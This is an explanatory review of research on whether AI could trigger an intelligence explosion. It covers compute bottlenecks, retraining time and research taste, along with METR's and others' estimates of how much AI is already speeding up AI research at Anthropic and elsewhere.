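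In the most recent revision, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether a single *r* is enough. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates how efficiently AI does the tasks it can already do from how many research tasks it can do. More copies of an AI are little use if people still have to do some essential part of the work. And if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both efficiency and capability are above 1.

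For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return of 3.45 is well above 1 but depends heavily on the assumption.

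Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments. The results suggest that the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

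However, an *r* just above 1 would make little difference within a year. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 1.07, the simple formula gives 16 doublings in the first year, compared with 12 at a steady pace, and reaches infinity only after almost two years. For an explosion to finish within a year, either *r* must be considerably higher or the initial speed-up must be very large.

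## What could slow the loop: computing power, training time and research judgment

In the equation behind *r*, labour is the only input to AI research. But a company with millions of AI researchers would still have to test ideas on its chips, wait for new models to finish training and decide which ideas to try. Extra researchers help less with these steps than with writing code. Some of the delays might add a few months, while others could make an explosion take well over a year.

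### Computing power for experiments

AI research is largely experimental because researchers can seldom tell from theory alone whether a new training method will work, and testing it takes computing power. A company that gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips could make better use of its existing chips. Sceptics expect that it would soon run out of ways to do so, and that progress would then depend on how many experiments the chips could run. Each new discovery would also take more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find.

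Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this objection precise with a production function, a formula economists use to relate output to inputs:

*Y* = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The two factors of ½ give the inputs equal weight. The exponent *ρ* sets how well one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is 1, they are interchangeable. If *ρ* is negative, plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other.

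To find the limit, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow. With a negative *ρ*, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches

*Y* = (½)^(1/*ρ*) = 2^(−1/*ρ*)

Unlimited labour can at most double the pace of progress if *ρ* is −1, but can raise it 32-fold if *ρ* is −0.2. The table also gives the pace for two finite amounts of labour. The smaller is the 900-fold increase that Davidson and Houlden assume at the start of an explosion.

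| *ρ* | 900 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson and Houlden's three years of AI progress in one year would take about a sixfold pace. By the formula, that pace is out of reach on fixed chips if *ρ* is below about −0.39. A twentyfold pace, enough for ten years' progress in one year, is out of reach if *ρ* is below about −0.23. Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, and the one most often cited in this debate, for American manufacturing, is about −0.4.

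Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure how easily AI companies can substitute computing for staff. They gathered headcounts, wages and computing prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying so many more chips that they take up a larger share of its budget. The size of this response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). There is a ceiling if σ is below 1 but not if it is above 1.

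Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which means chips and researchers replace each other easily. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, those close in size to a company's largest training runs, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

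The two versions reach different results because calculations got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. This could mean that they bought more calculations because the price fell, or that they kept paying for near-frontier experiments as the price rose because they couldn't do without them.

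The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but if it changed much, the near-frontier result could be badly wrong. The more optimistic result also depends heavily on how computing prices are calculated. Another method reduced it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to it to show which side the true value is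 on.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, to which Whitfill and Wu contributed, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers or twice the chips. Chan and colleagues also regard the question as open. To them, an explosion in software alone seems impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

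One reply to the objection is that researchers can run smaller experiments. Henry Josephson writes in a guest article for Epoch AI that a crux of the debate is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Forethought notes that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips, because total computing power for experiments was growing throughout.

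Automated AI researchers could also choose their experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. In a survey of eight human AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Economists' estimates of *ρ* are based on the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

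More efficient training also helps. A company that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability can run twice as many experiments on such models. But this doesn't increase the number of experiments it can run on models near the frontier, because it can use the same improvement to make its largest models better.

Forethought's best guess for *ρ* is between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion mostly unaffected. In the table, 900 times the labour gives a pace of 10 to 30 times today's across that range, and the large differences come later. But the guess rests partly on Forethought's judgment that a ceiling below ten is implausible, which it based on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what unlimited labour could do. Overall, it gave a 10% to 40% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in under a year without more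 chips.

Companies would keep buying chips during an explosion. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the ceiling in the formula rises in proportion to *K*. If chips for experiments grew at that rate, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to about 19 after twelve months. That increase would come too late for most of a one-year explosion, and some of it would be offset as new ideas became harder to find.

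A shortage of chips could also limit what new ideas are worth once researchers have found them. Since some past improvements, such as the transformer, work much better in large training runs, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is the ability of the AI, *A* the quality of its algorithms and *T* the computing power for training. If *T* stays fixed, *C* can't rise above *T*² however good the algorithms become. The paper also gives a reason why fixed computing power might limit progress less than this suggests. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their companies kept enlarging the runs. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

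Training data might run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. However, AI systems doing AI research can produce some of their own data by testing changes. Forethought looked for data bottlenecks that would stop an explosion from accelerating and found none convincing.

### Training runs that last months

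A company can use some improvements immediately, such as better prompts or cheaper ways to run an existing model. Others require training a new model from scratch, which takes about three months for a frontier model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the loop but not stop it.

A company can use better software to shorten its training runs. Suppose software normally has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The company can achieve this with one more doubling of training efficiency, by training an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.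 In a very aggressive scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two.

This assumes that training runs get shorter as AI gradually takes over research. If automation comes suddenly, the first few runs could still take months, even though the company's research is already about ten times faster. Forethought also modelled that case, and the table gives the time until its equations reach infinity.

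| *r* | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A 100-day training run makes the explosion about three times as long, so it takes more than a year if *r* is 1.3 or 1.5. Forethought thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become shorter beforehand or companies can get large gains without retraining. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how large such gains could be. But in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, retraining hardly changed the one-year probabilities.

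Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that most models neglect the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. In the usual equations, progress heads towards infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Once it can't fall further, because some experiment or training run has a minimum length, growth probably stops being faster than exponential.

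Progress could still be very fast without becoming infinite. With a new model every three months, each generation would have to be about 18 times better than the last to give a 100,000-fold improvement in a year. If the company could refine its existing model every two weeks, each refinement would need to improve it by only about 56%. A one-year explosion therefore depends heavily on whether AI can improve itself without a full training run.

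Adding researchers can't remove every delay, since some steps have to wait for the results of others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

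Better coordination tools, such as software for running teams of AI agents, let a company use more researchers at once. If those tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, Trammell finds that the explosion happens as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or growth may instead settle at a higher, steady rate. Researchers have barely studied how fast such tools improve.

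### The part that stays at human speed

Before full automation, some of the work will still need people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the largest speed-up possible when only part of a job gets faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

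times as fast. Doing 40% of the work 90 times as fast, for example, makes the whole job only about 65% faster.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a forty-hour week on decisions that only a person can make. If AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could do at most ten weeks' work in one week. If AI did the other 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, the total speed-up would be 9.2-fold. A twentyfold speed-up would require people to do less than 5% of the work.

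The usual reply is that the human part won't stay at 10%. If each doubling of the time horizon automated 60% of the remaining human part, as in Tadepalli's model, two doublings would shrink it from 10% to 4% and then to 1.6%, raising the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 25 and then to about 60. Chan and colleagues think that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but they say there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will matter.

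Amdahl's law also applies to the parts of an AI system. Suppose that training a model requires two processes of equal cost and AI can only improve one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and progress would then stall until AI could help with the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and argues that AI will very likely help with some parts of training more than others. The paper predicts that AI will help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new model architectures.

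### Research taste

A company can get more out of limited computing power if it chooses its experiments well, which takes research taste. In March 2026, Greenblatt considered this one of AI's main weaknesses. He found that AI systems made poor decisions in many fields unless the right choice was fairly obvious, and that their judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. This may be because taste comes mostly from the first, broad stage of training, where he thought progress was perhaps two or three times slower than in AI overall.

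He had seen the problem in his own work. When he asked an AI to improve something that AI researchers had already optimised heavily, it made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. It was bad at finding good ideas and at deciding how much effort each one deserved. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and much of the rest waiting for experiments to finish.

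Greenblatt argues that weak research taste could hold back an explosion by limiting what AI gets out of expensive experiments. AI that got more out of them than the best human experts would speed up research enormously and might even automate it completely. But that would require taste at least as good as theirs, which seemed to him at least several years away at the rate of improvement he saw then.

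But he thought AI could speed up research a lot without such good taste. As he understood it, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas, so engineers with mediocre taste who worked extremely fast would still get a lot done. AI might resemble them after only moderate improvement. People would supply many of the ideas, and the AI would do alone what might otherwise take months. In his own projects, he could often make up for poor judgment by having the AI do the work far more thoroughly than a person would. That doesn't work when each trial takes up a large share of a company's chips.

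AI's research judgment has improved since 2025. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. The comparison covered individual decisions, and a whole research programme needs more than that, but the result makes the estimate of "several years" look less reliable.

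### Gains that are already within reach

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay doubted that current AI brings forward the discoveries that matter most. In the commenter's view, each increase in computing power makes a new set of fairly easy improvements possible, and AI mostly helps a company find them sooner. AI speeds up discoveries that people would have made within two years on today's chips, but hardly speeds up those that would have taken fifteen years, because they depend on things AI can't yet do. A milestone due in 2029 without AI's help might then arrive in 2028, but one due in 2035 would still arrive in 2034 or 2035.

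If this is right, AI speeds up its own development mainly because better products bring in revenue that companies spend on chips. The commenter guessed that AI's surprising abilities might give companies ten times as much computing power by the early 2030s as they would otherwise have had. This effect would be large but would take years.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that AI quickly exhausts the easy gains. METR (2026) compared the cost of human and AI work on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement in speed cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that their progress more or less levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. However, the AI cost curve came from a single run, and the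 agents worked without human help. In real AI research, as The Decoder notes, people usually use AI as a tool, and they could direct it towards better ideas when it got stuck.

The argument is also about the AI of early 2026. An AI that could make the discoveries that would otherwise take fifteen years wouldn't face this limit, and the argument doesn't show when such an AI will exist.

### Delay or a longer explosion

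Weak research taste, work that only people can do, and AI that finds only the easy gains would mostly delay the start of an explosion. A company that still relies on people to overcome these problems hasn't fully automated its research. These problems could easily make a forecast for 2027 wrong, but they are weak evidence about how long takeoff would last once research no longer needed people.

Retraining would add perhaps 20% to the takeoff time if training runs had already become shorter. If automation came suddenly, while training runs still took three months, retraining could make an explosion take more than a year, unless *r* was high or refining existing models brought large gains. Limits on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once could also make it take more than a year, but nobody has measured these limits.

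A shortage of computing power for experiments could lengthen an intelligence explosion more than any other factor. The effect depends on *ρ*, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. If *ρ* is −0.4, as in American manufacturing, even an unlimited number of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would make slightly less than three years of progress in one year. With *ρ* at −0.2, they could in principle make more than ten.

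## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies haven't fully automated their research yet, but outsiders have begun to measure how much the companies' models already speed it up. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was the main reason.

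Other figures are much more dramatic than METR's. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, and in October the company's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast. These figures measure different things from METR's, though they are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What it measures | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of the new code comes from AI | Over 90% |
| Uplift on coding | How much more code each person produces | 8 times (April to June) |
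| Uplift on research labour | How much more useful work each researcher does, counting the whole job | About 2.5 times (April to June, one estimate) |
| Pace of AI progress | How fast the models improve, compared with before | About 2 times (October) |

### From code to progress

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster a team works. That share could reach 90% because AI replaces most of the code people used to write, or because people write as much as before and AI adds nine times as much. According to The Decoder, developers at Anthropic produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. If AI wrote 90% of it, people were still writing about four fifths as much code as before.

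Anthropic itself called the figure of eight times as much code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI often writes longer programs for the same purpose. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives the example of redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one quick check.

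Kwa estimated what the eightfold increase means for a researcher's whole job. In the simplest version,

*U* = *M*^*β*

Here *U* is the uplift on research labour, *M* is the increase in code, and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half, and AI doesn't help with other work such as thinking, writing and planning experiments, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

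This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried other values of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more code makes up for less of everything else.

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift on research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

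The uplift is nearly the same whether other work is the bottleneck or code is a good replacement for it. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so they must code far faster to produce eight times as much code, and they spend the hours they save on the other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough. The similarity is partly luck, because the two effects cancel out almost exactly when code output has grown about sevenfold or eightfold.

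The estimate depends more on the quality of the code than on σ. If AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and correcting for longer programs reduces it to about 2. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, an estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed.

Research speeds up by less than the researchers do, because they still share the same chips for experiments. Kwa uses a formula that he takes from Greenblatt:

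research speed = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

This is close to the case where *ρ* is 0 in the previous section, with slightly more weight on labour. If computing power stays the same, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. Greenblatt's own estimate of the labour uplift was 1.7, which makes research 1.3 times as fast. This roughly matches the overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that he had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

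Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and AI coding tools do little to speed that up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress. On that assumption, if eight times as much code makes software research 1.8 times as fast, overall progress becomes only 1.4 times as fast.

### Trials and surveys

Most direct measurements of uplift come from programmers outside the leading companies. METR (2026) ran a trial starting in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, and chose at random which of their planned tasks they could use AI for. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. In the new trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The two groups were therefore about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, although both margins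 of error include no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low because the study left out the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The developers were using the AI of late 2025, so their results are weak evidence about Anthropic a year later.

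Surveys avoid this problem, but they depend on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for many tasks that are quick to do but not worth much.

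Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven people answered 10 times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

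Anthropic's staff report larger gains than this. In a March 2026 survey of 130 staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower. The 12-fold figure from October is an average from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). If the staff were estimating speed, and speed overstates value as much as it did in METR's survey, a 12-fold increase in speed would mean about 6 to 8 times the value.

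### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic measures how fast the models themselves improved. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used in training. Some of the scores were for unreleased models, which METR didn't test itself. METR accepted no payment for the work, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

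The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. METR found that these scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit. Whether a rise from 140 to 150 is as big an advance as a rise from 150 to 160 depends on how the difficulty of the tests is spread out, which METR had to assume. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone is compatible with almost no acceleration.

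METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled also rests on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team wasn't unanimous about the doubling, and said a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

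Anthropic's own figures give the doubling some support. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

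### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That guess is about the pace in October 2026, whereas the 1.9 figure covers the whole year since October 2025. METR thought other factors probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began, so AI may have caused much less than 80% of the year's extra progress. One of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

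METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But other explanations remain. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-off boost from reasoning training, but later.

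This is a serious alternative, because OpenAI's progress stayed faster after 2024, and nobody credited coding agents at the time. A lasting increase in pace therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI also found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. METR may have had good reasons to attribute most of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted them.

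Some of the increase could also be a single jump. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April and growth at the old rate otherwise. The unreleased models make that less plausible, because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's data and shows that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. If that is right, METR's figure of 1.9 overstates how fast Anthropic will keep improving.

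METR's estimate of the acceleration also fell, to 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. METR saw two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, making the recent rise look too steep, or its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The tests may also exaggerate the acceleration. Most have a clear goal and an answer a computer can check, and AI advances fastest on such tasks. METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Models could therefore double their rate of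 improvement on the index while improving much more slowly at research.

### Working back from a doubled pace

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, since its effect shrinks at each step from labour to progress. Cotra (2026) calculated the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

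The first step is from overall progress to software. If software normally provides a fraction *s* of progress and the rest comes from growth in computing power at its usual rate, the overall pace is

1 + *s*(*x* − 1)

where *x* is how much faster software is improving. To reach an overall pace of 2, *x* must be 3 if software provides half of progress, and 2.5 if it provides two thirds. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is so uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

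The second step is to infer the labour uplift from the software speed-up. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up. This gives a labour uplift of between 4 and 9.

That would be enough to double the pace at first, but not to sustain it. A company whose software improves three times as fast also uses up the easy ideas three times as fast, so it needs a workforce that grows faster than before. Because it is still hiring people at about the old rate, AI has to make up the difference. Cotra therefore estimates that the uplift needed by now is about 10, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less. She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers working in parallel.

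Cotra's uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But the staff's figure is probably too high, for the same reasons that apply to other surveys, and Cotra's figure is based on METR's central estimate. Lifland and colleagues took METR's 80% into account and estimated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress, applying Cotra's first two steps to 1.7 gives an uplift of about 6.

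Even 6 is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter. Part of the gap may be real growth. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and its models have improved since then. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. The same two steps turn that into a labour uplift of about 2, close to Kwa's estimate, so the uplift would have tripled in about six months. The feedback loop could be speeding up, or METR's figure for October could be too high.

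Another check comes from Anthropic, which reported in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the figure on ratings from its own models. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took people no time and they did the rest at their old speed, the labour uplift would be only 1.35. An uplift of 6 would require them to do the other 74% about four and a half times as fast, and an uplift of 10 more than seven times as fast.

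This is possible, because Claude also does much of the work on projects that people lead. But the calculation treats the 26% as a share of the work people did before AI. If Claude leads some work that nobody would otherwise have done, people must have sped up even more on the rest. The 26% therefore fits an uplift of 3 or 4 better than one of 10.

Either way, the speed-up is well short of the one that starts the intelligence explosion in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. In their median case, software improves 8 times as fast once AI does all the research, compared with the 2 to 3 times that Cotra infers for October. METR's report was still Lifland and colleagues' main reason for moving their forecasts to 2027, because they expect the speed-up to keep growing.

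### What people still do

AI can speed up research by helping people do it, which is mainly how it helps at Anthropic, according to Brinsa's summary of METR's account. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they try far more of them. If one idea in twenty works, a team that tests 40 ideas a month instead of 20 will find two improvements instead of one, even if AI suggests none of the ideas.

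OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI didn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as these activities had.

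As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

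## Why AI advances fastest on tasks that are easy to specify and check

AI writes most of Anthropic's code but does little by itself in the most important parts of training a model. One likely reason is that a computer can test a piece of code in seconds, while nobody can test a research direction that quickly.

A task is easy to specify if someone can state its goal completely in advance, and easy to verify if a computer can check the result automatically with little compute. Many tasks are both, but planning a wedding is easy to specify and hard to verify. A couple can ask for a venue within budget, caterers, a photographer and a seating chart for 100 guests in one paragraph. But no program can tell whether the plans are any good, and the couple can't repeat the wedding to compare caterers.

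In January, Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of organising such a wedding by the end of 2026, and the same chance of writing a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified. She considered the paper forecast beaten "in spirit". AI was still far from organising the wedding, despite ample demand for such a service. Organising a wedding also involves dealing with vendors and guests, so checkability may not explain the whole difference.

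AI research also has tasks that are easy to specify but hard to check. For example, "train the best possible model with these chips" is completely specified, but checking whether a new method helps can take a full training run.

### Two uses for a cheap check

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues that an easy check helps both while a company trains the AI and while the AI works.

In training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the company reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Rob Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the amount of this automatic feedback is apparently the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. But AI companies have also worked harder on coding than on any other skill, because it sells well and helps with their own research. Some of AI's faster progress in coding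 therefore comes from this extra effort, and similar effort might bring gains in other skills.

An AI can write tests as it works, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat. Several AIs can write tests separately, so that a mistake in one set does less damage. Bad decisions matter less because the AI usually gets a chance to notice them.

METR's results suggest how much a reliable check could help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. An AI with a reliable check could retry the tasks in that last group until it passed, which would raise its success rate from a half to about two thirds. Retrying wouldn't help as much without a check, because the AI wouldn't know which attempt to submit.

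Greenblatt sorts tasks by who can check them. The examples here are only illustrations.

| Kind of task | Can the company check it in training? | Can the AI check it while working? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Yes | Yes | Reproducing the behaviour of an existing program |
| Checkable only in training | Yes | No | An exam with a hidden answer key |
| Hard to check | Not readily | No | Choosing a research direction |

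He thinks AI's performance drops much more between the top two rows than between the bottom two. If so, the advantage comes mostly from the AI's ability to check its own work, and less from training.

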